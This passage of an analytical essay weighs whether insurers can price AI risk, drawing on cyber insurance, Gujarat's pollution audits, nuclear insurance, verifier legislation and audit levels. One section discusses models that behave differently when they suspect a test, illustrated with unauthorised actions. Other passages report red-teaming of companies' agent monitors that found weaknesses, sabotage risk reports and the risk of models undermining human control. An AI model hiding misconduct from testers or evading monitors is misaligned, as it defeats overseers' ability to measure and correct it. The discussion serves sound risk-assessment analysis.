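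But the gap would have widened even if the better insurers had done nothing special in 2020. Suppose the two groups had loss ratios of 20% and 73% in 2019, and everyone's losses then rose by 40% while premiums stayed the same. The ratios would become 28% and 102%, and the gap would grow from 53 points to 74. A 40% rise is easy to believe, since the surge led insurers to double and triple premiums.

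The original gap still needs an explanation. NAIC's figures for 2024 give a loss ratio for each of the 20 largest groups. The five lowest average 24% and the five highest 85%, a gap of 61 points in a year without a comparable surge. Better selection could produce such a gap, but so could several other things:

- **Price.** An insurer that charges 50% more for the same clients has a loss ratio of 40% where its rival has 60%.
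- **Type of cover.** Some insurers sell more excess cover, which pays only after another policy runs out. It produces few paid claims, but these can be large.
- **Luck.** A single $10 million claim adds about 6 points to the loss ratio of Ascot, the smallest of the 20, and less than 2 points to that of Chubb, the largest.

Luck matters even more because the comparison sorts insurers by their loss ratios. If all 20 insurers had identical clients, five would still have the lowest ratios each year.

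Individual insurers' loss ratios don't show a clear advantage for those that monitor their clients. Trout and colleagues name Beazley and Corvus, which Travelers owns, as insurers that combine cover with sophisticated help on security. Beazley had the lowest loss ratio of the 20 in 2024, at 9%, compared with a simple average of 52%. Travelers as a whole had 54%, and At-Bay, which scans its clients throughout the year, had 56%. One year is too short to judge any of them, and insurers with riskier clients may have more reason to monitor.

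Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. The difference fits their view, but firms that buy insurance may be better run to begin with, and insurers turn away some of the worst-run firms.

Client selection probably explains part of the gap, since scans can identify clients who claim more often. To find out how much, researchers would need to follow the same insurers for several years and compare clients of similar size with similar cover. Even a large effect would be weak evidence about audits, because these insurers selected their clients mainly with forms, calls and scans.

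### What crude premiums can still do

Trout's second reply is that even if insurers can't tell careful AI companies from careless ones, premiums based on size or scale of use would make risky activity more expensive, as long as insurers get the total roughly right. Trout argues that this would slow the race between AI companies, though it would not reward a company for taking more care.

Suppose an AI agent causes an average of 10 cents of insured losses per task, and the insurer charges every client 10 cents per task. A firm that earns only 5 cents from a task will stop using the agent for it. But a firm that could halve its losses by spending 2 cents per task would save the insurer 5 cents without lowering its own premium. The flat premium can also lead a careful client that causes only 4 cents of losses per task to give up tasks worth 8 cents to it, even though those tasks are worth more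 than the losses they cause.

The effect also depends on what the insurer bases the premium on. A typical cyber premium rises with revenue, so a firm that tripled its use of AI agents without earning more would pay the same. To discourage risky activity, the insurer would have to measure AI use and base the premium on it.

Getting the total right is harder than Trout suggests. Trout cites cyber insurance's profitability and well-controlled loss ratios as evidence that crude measures work, but insurers regained control after the ransomware surge by charging millions of policyholders more. An insurer that covered five AI developers and paid $1 billion for one accident would have to charge each developer an extra $40 million a year for five years to recover the money, and any of them could switch insurers before then.

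## Evidence from other industries on who hires the inspector

An insurer that wants to reward careful clients needs audit findings it can trust, but cyber insurers rarely choose or pay the auditors. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from an experiment outside insurance.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory picks its auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

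Gujarat already had rules against lenient auditors. It recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and at most plants an honest audit would have cost more. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

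To check the auditors' reports, engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors' visits. Among plants that hired their own auditors, 93% were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke according to the auditors, but only 41% were according to the engineers. The auditors also reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of these plants, while the engineers found readings in that range at only 19%. An insurer could hardly have used such reports to rank the plants by risk, because most of the reported readings were so similar.

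In the other half of the sample, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

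The table covers all the pollutants that engineers rechecked near the end of the second year.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Within the limit, according to the auditor | Within the limit, according to the repeat check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| The researchers | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

At least a third of the passes were false when the plant hired the auditor, compared with about one in twelve under the new arrangement. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, so better auditors don't explain the difference. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant.

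About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. An insurer that refused only its worst applicants might see a similar pattern, with little improvement among the rest.

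### What an insurer could copy

An insurer could choose the auditor, pay a flat fee and recheck some of the work. If an audit and a repeat check each cost $5,000, rechecking one in five audits would raise the average cost to $6,000. The insurer could also pay more for accuracy. When accuracy payments began in Gujarat, the pollution that auditors reported at the assigned plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations. The timing is consistent with the payments causing the rise, but the researchers introduced them at all of these plants at the same time, so something else could have caused it.

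Copying only one part might achieve little. The experiment tested all the parts together, and Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. A higher fee doesn't make an auditor honest if nobody checks the work. Repeat checks are weak if the client can still hire an auditor known to be lenient.

Plants in Gujarat had to use the auditor they were assigned. No single insurer could impose that rule, because an applicant can go to a rival that doesn't require an audit. The regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it had disconnected about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. An insurer can only raise the price or withdraw cover, which matters less to a client that can do without insurance.

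The repeat checks also relied on a standard way to measure pollution. An insurer could have a second tester repeat an evaluation of an AI model, as long as the developer still offered the same version. It would be harder to recheck an auditor's opinion that a company's managers take safety seriously.

The central fund had no money at stake in the results, so the experiment shows the value of an independent payer, but not of one that bears the losses. An insurer isn't neutral, since it may want a lenient report when it is trying to win a client and a harsh one when it wants a reason to charge more. The experiment also compared audits with pollution, not with insurance claims, so it can't show how much a truthful report should change a premium.

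### Laboratories, fire grades and crash tests

Insurers have paid for inspections themselves when a new technology exposed them to large losses. In 1894, fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), to test electrical equipment. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who paid the claims when its mistakes led to fires.

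UL's mark shows whether a product has passed, so it is better suited to setting a condition of cover than to calculating a discount. The testers also had the advantage of being able to overload a wire in a laboratory and watch it overheat. This gave them good reason, without relying on claims records, to think that a safer design would prevent fires.

Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, which seems to create the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they want strict tests. But much of the harm from frontier AI could fall on people who never chose to use it. If Weil is right, who pays the tester matters less than whether someone with influence over the tester wants accurate results.

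Fire insurers can also use a community's grade to price insurance for buildings there, since a fire does less damage if firefighters arrive quickly and have enough water. The Insurance Services Office, a US company that supplies insurers with data, produces these grades with its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which scores a community's fire department, water supply and emergency communications. Trout and colleagues want a similar schedule for AI agents.

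A community grade is the same for a careful owner and a careless one on the same street. To tell them apart, an insurer has to look at each building, including its construction and sprinklers. An AI insurer would likewise need to examine both the model and the deployer's safeguards.

US car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and rates how well they protect people. It also rates systems that brake for pedestrians. Weil considers this a closer precedent for AI than UL, because a pedestrian has no say in which car a driver buys. The driver's insurer pays for the injury, so it has a reason to want accurate ratings even if the driver doesn't care.

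Weil gives no figures for how much a good rating lowers a premium, but car insurers can check whether a rating predicts claims. If an insurer covers 100,000 cars of one model, and each has a 5% chance of a claim in a year, it should expect 5,000 claims that year, and chance will rarely move the total by more than about 3%. The insurer could therefore detect a 10% difference in claims between two such models within a year, although it would still have to allow for differences between their drivers.

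Insurers that fund a laboratory together also avoid the free-rider problem that discourages each of them from buying its own audits. They can pool claims data too. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which used shared records of medical malpractice claims to develop safer practices and contributed to a sharp fall in deaths.

### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for AI developers, because its insurers have few clients and could face enormous losses. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies (23 in 2019), sells US reactor operators the liability cover that federal law requires. At the start of 2019, it insured 58 operating power reactor sites.

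American Nuclear Insurers writes in *Engineering for Safety* that its engineers inspect sites partly to gather information for underwriting and rating, and that they examine releases into the environment and workers' protection from radiation, among other things. These inspections supplement those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so the insurers don't have to judge a reactor's safety by themselves.

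Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the inspectors' findings feed into an "Engineering Rating Factor", which can add a surcharge to a site's premium. This is the clearest case here of an insurer's own inspection changing a client's price. The factor correlates with NRC reports and the industry body's safety index, so different inspectors tend to agree about which sites are better run. This agreement doesn't show that the surcharge matches the difference in expected losses.

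There are too few serious reactor accidents for loss data to settle the question. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes underwriters' judgement as the main factor in setting premiums. A reactor's size and location usually have the greatest effect, because they determine how much damage an accident could do. Underwriters then add credits or charges for each reactor's operating record, including its radioactive releases and its compliance with regulations. Much of this account came from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) itself.

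In 2019, a site with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for $450 million of cover. If any claim were for the full $450 million, that premium would equal the expected loss from a 1 in 456 yearly chance of a claim. But ANI sets aside about 75% of each liability premium to pay claims, and after ten years it returns part of that money, depending on the whole industry's losses. It returned about 92% of the money set aside from 2008 premiums, or 70% of the premiums. At that rate, the site would end up paying about $296,000, which corresponds to a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 1,500.

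The refunds let insurers set premiums high enough to be safe and correct them later. The size of the refunds has varied widely. For example, ANI returned only 21% of the money set aside from 1989 premiums. An insurer of AI developers could use the same method without knowing the right price in advance. But each client's refund depends on everyone's claims, so the method does little to reward the safest client.

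Trout also cites a 1981 study that worked backwards from premiums to estimate what insurers believed about nuclear accidents. The insurers seemed to expect serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while an official 1975 study had put the figure at once in 20,000. With 100 reactors running, those rates would mean one accident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. According to Trout, a 1992 study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

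This is impressive, but less so than it first appears. The 1981 study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so insurers may already have raised their estimates. Premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, which can make insurers look more pessimistic than they are. No US commercial power reactor has had such an accident since 1979, although a rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about ten over 4,000 reactor-years. Either reactors became much safer or the insurers' figure was too high for the decades that followed. The figure also describes the average reactor, so it is not evidence of whether inspectors could pick out the dangerous ones.

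ANI is also unusual because it is, by Trout's description, a state-sanctioned monopoly. An operator that dislikes an inspection can't switch to a more lenient insurer, which makes ANI more like the Gujarat experiment than like the cyber market.

### Doubts about insurers as regulators

Most of these precedents come from people who want insurers to do more. In 2022, before Schwarcz worked on AI with Wolff, he and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, argued that insurers seldom make an activity safer than it would have been without insurance. In their view, most of what insurers do about safety only limits moral hazard.

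Trout lists the failures that critics such as Abraham and Schwarcz point to. Insurers have underpriced risks to win market share and failed to coordinate with one another. Some have encouraged clients to hide information or complete box-ticking exercises that protect them from lawsuits, which can reduce an insurer's claims without reducing the harm.

Trout accepts that insurance can make things worse, and tries to work out when it doesn't. Insurers should help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the insured company. A company may already take too little care to prevent these accidents, because it could never pay for all the damage and its customers aren't the ones at risk. This describes nuclear power better than most cyber insurance, and it may describe AI developers too. But a company that was careless before buying insurance can remain careless afterwards if its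 insurer doesn't inspect it.

### Verifiers or insurers for AI developers

US legislators are considering who should check AI developers. Under some proposals, the government would set safety goals and license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify whether developers meet those goals. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire these organisations to audit their risk management. Connecticut has passed a law setting up a pilot with up to five such organisations.

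Supporters include the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the policy writer Dean Ball and Fathom, a nonprofit that has drafted model legislation. They argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Competing verifiers would know the technology better and could update their standards faster, while the government could revoke the licence of any that became too lenient. A verifier can also tell a developer to fix a danger without first putting a price on it, which matters for AI because the size of a risk is often harder to establish than its existence.

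Weil objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could shop around for a rating agency that would approve them, and he expects developers to do the same. A failed California bill, SB 813, would also have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. In his view, such a shield encourages developers to do only what earns the certificate.

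Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer could employ the same specialists as a verifier or hire an independent firm, but it would lose money if their assessment was wrong. It could keep monitoring the developer during the policy and reassess the risk after a major change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights for anyone to download. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Weil says this would not require it to judge which models are safe.

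The Gujarat results support Weil's objection. Gujarat licensed its auditors and could strike them off, yet false reports were common. But the experiment shows a way to fix the problem without insurers. A government could assign verifiers to developers at random, pay them from a levy on the industry and recheck their work. Weil's objection therefore applies to licensed verifiers only when developers hire them.

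Cyber insurance is the main evidence that having its own money at risk may not be enough to make an insurer verify carefully. Cyber insurers also lose money when they misjudge risk, yet most still rely on forms and scans. Weil himself says that bearing risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient. The incentive to verify is weaker still when claims are rare, as they would be with only a handful of developers to insure, because an insurer could charge half the right price for years and still appear well run.

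An insurer also has little reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost $100 billion. An audit that halved the chance would save the insurer an average of $5 million a year and prevent $500 million of expected harm. Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. But somebody would have to decide whether an assessment was false, which takes much of the expertise he hopes the government can do without.

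Trout's proposal deals with some of these problems by copying nuclear insurance more closely. He would require a few major developers to buy a large amount of cover for specific catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owns, since no outsider's money would then be at stake. With one jointly owned insurer, developers couldn't shop for a lenient inspector, and each would have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

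The small number of developers would still limit how much they could cover. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, more than $16 billion is available for a US nuclear accident. Site policies provide the first $500 million, and nearly all the rest would come from charges on every reactor operator after the accident. Five AI developers would each have to promise about $3 billion to match that total.

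Developers could also face both requirements. Weil says Congress could pass an amendment linking the FRONTIER Act's verifiers to insurance. If insurers received the verifiers' reports, and developers could neither choose the verifier nor withhold the report, insurers would have findings they could trust without negotiating access with each client. They would still have to decide how much a bad report should add to the premium.

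## What tests and audits of AI developers can show

An insurer reading a verifier's report on an AI developer would want to know how often the developer's models will lead to claims and how much those claims will cost, but testers and auditors mostly try to answer other questions.

| Assessment | What it measures | What it could tell an insurer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Share of fixed tasks a model gets right | Which models make fewer errors | Whether the errors cost anyone money |
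| Evaluation under realistic conditions | How often a system fails at work like the client's | How many errors to expect in a year | Share of errors that lead to claims |
| Red teaming | Whether skilled testers can force a failure, and how bad it is | The upper range of severity, and what to repair | How often anyone will try the same thing |
| Audit of a developer's practices | Whether the company does what it says about safety and security | How far to trust the other results | Any figure in claims or money |

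### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Anyone with access to a model can run one, and the result is relevant to every firm that uses the model. Benchmarks are also cheap to run. Running the Intelligence Index, a suite of tests from Artificial Analysis, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. This figure comes from a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, summarised in Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Gallagher Re nevertheless concluded that benchmarks are a poor basis for underwriting.

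Some benchmarks no longer do much to distinguish the leading models because the best scores are close together near the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. Developers also increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable at work. And a model can score well but still invent facts or misread instructions, the sort of failures that lead to lawsuits.

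Gallagher Re also worries about correlated losses. It argues that narrow tests encourage developers to build models that behave alike, and that current methods don't measure whether many insured firms would suffer the same failure at once. Finally, it objects that fixed safeguards can't cover the almost unlimited range of requests users can make. This objection is weaker than the others. Crash tests can't cover every possible accident either, but car insurers can check crash ratings against claims.

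Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to measure the unreliability that ordinary benchmarks don't show. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

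On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If a model with 97% accuracy failed at random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times out of 16 only 61% of the time. The higher figure of 86% means that a model tends to fail repeatedly on certain questions. A deployer whose agent performs one of those tasks all day could see far more errors than the average suggests, while another deployer of the same model sees almost none. If many of an insurer's clients use the model for the same error-prone task, they may have losses at the same time.

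These error rates don't describe ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had answered wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and an agent that reads invoices as text might never face a visual task. People answered the original version of each question correctly 91% of the time, even though the researchers had dropped the questions people found hardest. A 3% error rate therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent a worse risk than the employees whose errors an insurer already covers.

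### Testing for rare failures

In an evaluation under realistic conditions, testers give a system the instructions, tools and data it would have at work. To test an AI customer service agent, they might replay thousands of past requests. This kind of evaluation comes closest to measuring how often a system fails, which an insurer needs to know, but expensive failures are too rare to show up in most tests.

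The agent in the earlier example handles 100,000 requests a year and causes one claim every ten years, or one per million requests. Testers would need to run about 3 million requests without such a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. In Kelly and colleagues' test, each model gave 3,264 answers. Even a perfect score would have ruled out only error rates above about 1 in 1,100, or about 92 errors a year for this agent.

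Testers can run a simple chatbot millions of times, but someone still has to judge whether each answer would have cost the client money. An insurer could therefore get a good estimate of how often common errors occur, though it would have to guess how many of them lead to claims.

The tested system also has to match the one in use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a system's behaviour depends on its filters, tools, memory and other settings as well as on the model. A developer can't test every combination that its customers will build, so its own evaluation is only a starting point for estimating a deployer's risk.

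### Models that suspect a test

A realistic evaluation can still mislead if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour in response. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

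Suppose model A takes an unauthorised action in 1% of real tasks and model B in 0.5%, but neither does so when it suspects it is being tested. If A suspects this in 80% of tests and B in 20%, testers will measure rates of 0.2% for A and 0.4% for B. An insurer using these rates would wrongly rank B as riskier and underestimate A's rate fivefold.

A model doesn't necessarily behave differently when its output mentions that it might be in a test. Test detection also matters less for ordinary mistakes, since a model that can't read a smudged invoice will misread it in a test too. It matters most for harmful actions that the model could have avoided. These may produce few claims but could produce some of the largest.

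In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of auditing may be premature for the most extreme of these risks. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra says there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months, a shorter period than the year that most insurance policies cover.

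### Red teaming

Red teaming is better at finding faults than at showing how many there are. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later did the same with OpenAI's monitoring system. Both exercises revealed several new weaknesses.

An insurer couldn't tell from the number of findings which company was safer. As with penetration tests, that number depends on the testers' skill, the time they had and what they were allowed to attack. The chance that a weakness leads to a loss also depends on how often a person or an AI agent exploits it.

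The findings are more useful for estimating the severity of losses than their frequency. If testers trick a deployer's agent into approving a $2 million payment, the insurer knows that a single fraud could use up a $1 million policy limit. Even without knowing how often such a fraud will happen, the insurer can refuse to sell a higher limit or require the deployer to have a person approve large payments.

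### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole, because an accurate report on one system can mislead readers about the company. A developer's public product may be well controlled while its staff use a riskier model internally. A developer may also protect its public service but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, open to theft. A thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

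Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors check for themselves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, tested from outside; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
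| 2: moderate | Months | A partial view inside key systems; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | As level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

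In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 was at best very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible, though both might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. Their contributors include staff from METR, UL Solutions and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, some of whom would benefit from more demand for audits.

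Level 1 is barely an audit, since the auditors take much of what the company tells them at face value. Some assessments are even less thorough. For its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. This process resembles a cyber insurance application form followed by a phone call and a quick scan.

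Later in 2026, METR got much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. The team reviewed internal data, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. This resembles level 2 in length and access, but METR studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

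### What insurers could do with the results

Brundage and colleagues say that audits could supply the "standardized, quantifiable risk data" needed to insure developers, and that insurers could offer better terms to deployers that build on audited models.

The first use requires more from an audit than the paper's examples provide. One sample conclusion, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack, is useful but doesn't give a probability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two of its models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. That phrase could describe a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If sabotage triggered the full payout on a $1 billion policy, the expected annual loss would be $1 million in the first case and $10,000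 in the second.

Brundage and colleagues partly accept this limit. They think insurance is more likely to help with the operational risks of using AI systems than with the fundamentally uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

The second use makes audits economic for small clients by spreading the cost of one audit across them. If 10,000 deployers use the same model, a $600,000 audit costs $60 per deployer, compared with at least $5,000 for one firm's security audit. But the audit would distinguish deployers only by the model they use. Suppose 80% of an insurer's clients use models that have passed an audit and the rest make twice as many claims. The relativities would be 0.83 for the first group and 1.67 for the second. Nobody has measured the true ratio, which might be 1.1 rather than 2. If every large developer passes, the insurer still can't rank them.

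Brundage and colleagues would let companies fix problems before publication, so developers may also look more alike in published reports than they did when the auditors arrived. The fixes should make the models safer, which is the main purpose, but they leave an insurer with less information about which company was careless. METR came closest to comparing developers directly in its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models. METR also wrote a private report for each company. An insurer would probably learn most by comparing those private reports, if the companies would share them.

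Brundage and colleagues also want insurers and others to pay for research into the quality of audits, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Such research might be the best short-term use of insurers' money. When two auditors disagree about a developer, at least one is wrong, and an insurer that trusts the wrong one will misprice its cover.

### What an insurer would be allowed to see

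METR published the results of its eleven-week assessment in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted evidence.

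An audit report can be useful to an insurer that can't see the evidence behind it. Banks, for example, lend to companies based on audited accounts without seeing the auditor's working papers. An insurer that trusts a report's conclusion could use it to refuse cover or impose a condition. To set a price, however, it would need to estimate how likely bad outcomes are, which is harder without the evidence.

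A public report can also be accurate but leave out important detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic produced in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher but could plausibly exceed 2. Readers of the public version could not tell from it how close to a factor of 2 the company thought it was.

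That difference could decide whether a policy stays in force. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An insurer that required the models to stay below that threshold as a condition of cover would have wanted the private version.

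METR's publication terms vary between assessments. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1. For the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR does publish findings that criticize developers. In May 2026, it said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse (METR, 2026).

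Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to a company's board, its relevant executives and sometimes its regulators. Insurers, like other outsiders, would by default get only a summary. An insurer could ask for more before agreeing to sell cover, and companies already show secrets to potential buyers under strict confidentiality terms. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions also applies less to an insurer, which doesn't build competing models.

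But large policies often involve several insurers as well as brokers and reinsurers, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its internet-facing systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoned conclusions.

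Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the consultant Joerg Proeve, describes resistance from both clients and insurers. Clients fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them when they make a claim. Insurers have a reason not to look for weaknesses, because they may be sued if they find one and do nothing about it. Proeve wants an independent body to act as an intermediary, as a credit rating agency does between borrower and lender. Weil's warning about rating agencies applies here, so the body would need income that didn't depend on the companies it rated.

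Gallagher Re's report describes a more basic problem, which is lack of access to the models. Anthropic released its first Mythos model only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re argues that a model "cannot be meaningfully priced" unless outsiders can evaluate it. Insurers would charge for their uncertainty, which would raise premiums even if expected losses stayed the same.

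Restricted release does stop insurers from running their own tests, but it doesn't rule out independent testing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the first Mythos model and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, did about as well on the same cyberattack tests. Insurers could therefore learn roughly what a model like Mythos could do, even though Mythos itself wasn't public. They still lack a way to estimate from those results how many claims to expect.

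### How a report ages

METR published its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and one for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. If an insurer had sold a one-year policy based on the first summary, then within three months its client could have been using a model the summary didn't cover.

Kelly and colleagues had the same problem. They finished writing their questions in late July and published in November, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out in between. One model they had planned to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had become unavailable by the time testing began, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A deployer's model could likewise be replaced without the deployer changing anything.

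A report can go out of date even if the model stays the same. A developer may relax a filter or add a tool, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Deployers also find new uses for the model. Suppose an agent's error rate halves during the year, but its owner lets it approve payments five times as large. If losses rise in proportion to the payments, the expected loss becomes two and a half times as large. Trout and colleagues see this pattern across the industry, with capability improving faster than reliability.

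METR's estimate suggests that such changes are speeding up. By its measure, Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they would have in about two years at the earlier pace. If the faster pace continues, a report that would once have stayed fairly accurate for a year might now stay so for six months.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. Four level 1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, which may be more than one level 2 audit. Auditors haven't agreed on which changes are material. A deployer whose discount depended on the report could lose the discount because of an update it neither chose nor knew about.

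A report could instead cover later models in advance. Anthropic argued in its 2025 sabotage report that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope. An insurer could rely on this only if an outsider could tell when a new model fell outside that scope.

A company's habits change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, which fits an annual policy well. If an audit finds that a developer ignores its own release rules, that may still be true at renewal, long after the developer's benchmark scores are out of date. But findings about governance and safety culture are the hardest to convert into a premium.

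### No link yet between tests and claims

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows AI developers or deployers from their test or audit results to later insurance claims. Proeve writes that he has seen no public demonstration linking a test result to the frequency of losses, then to their severity, and finally to the risk across all of an insurer's clients. Gallagher Re similarly concludes that current evaluation methods are not fit for underwriting, Global Reinsurance reports. Trout and colleagues still propose that insurers use test scores in place of the claims data they lack.

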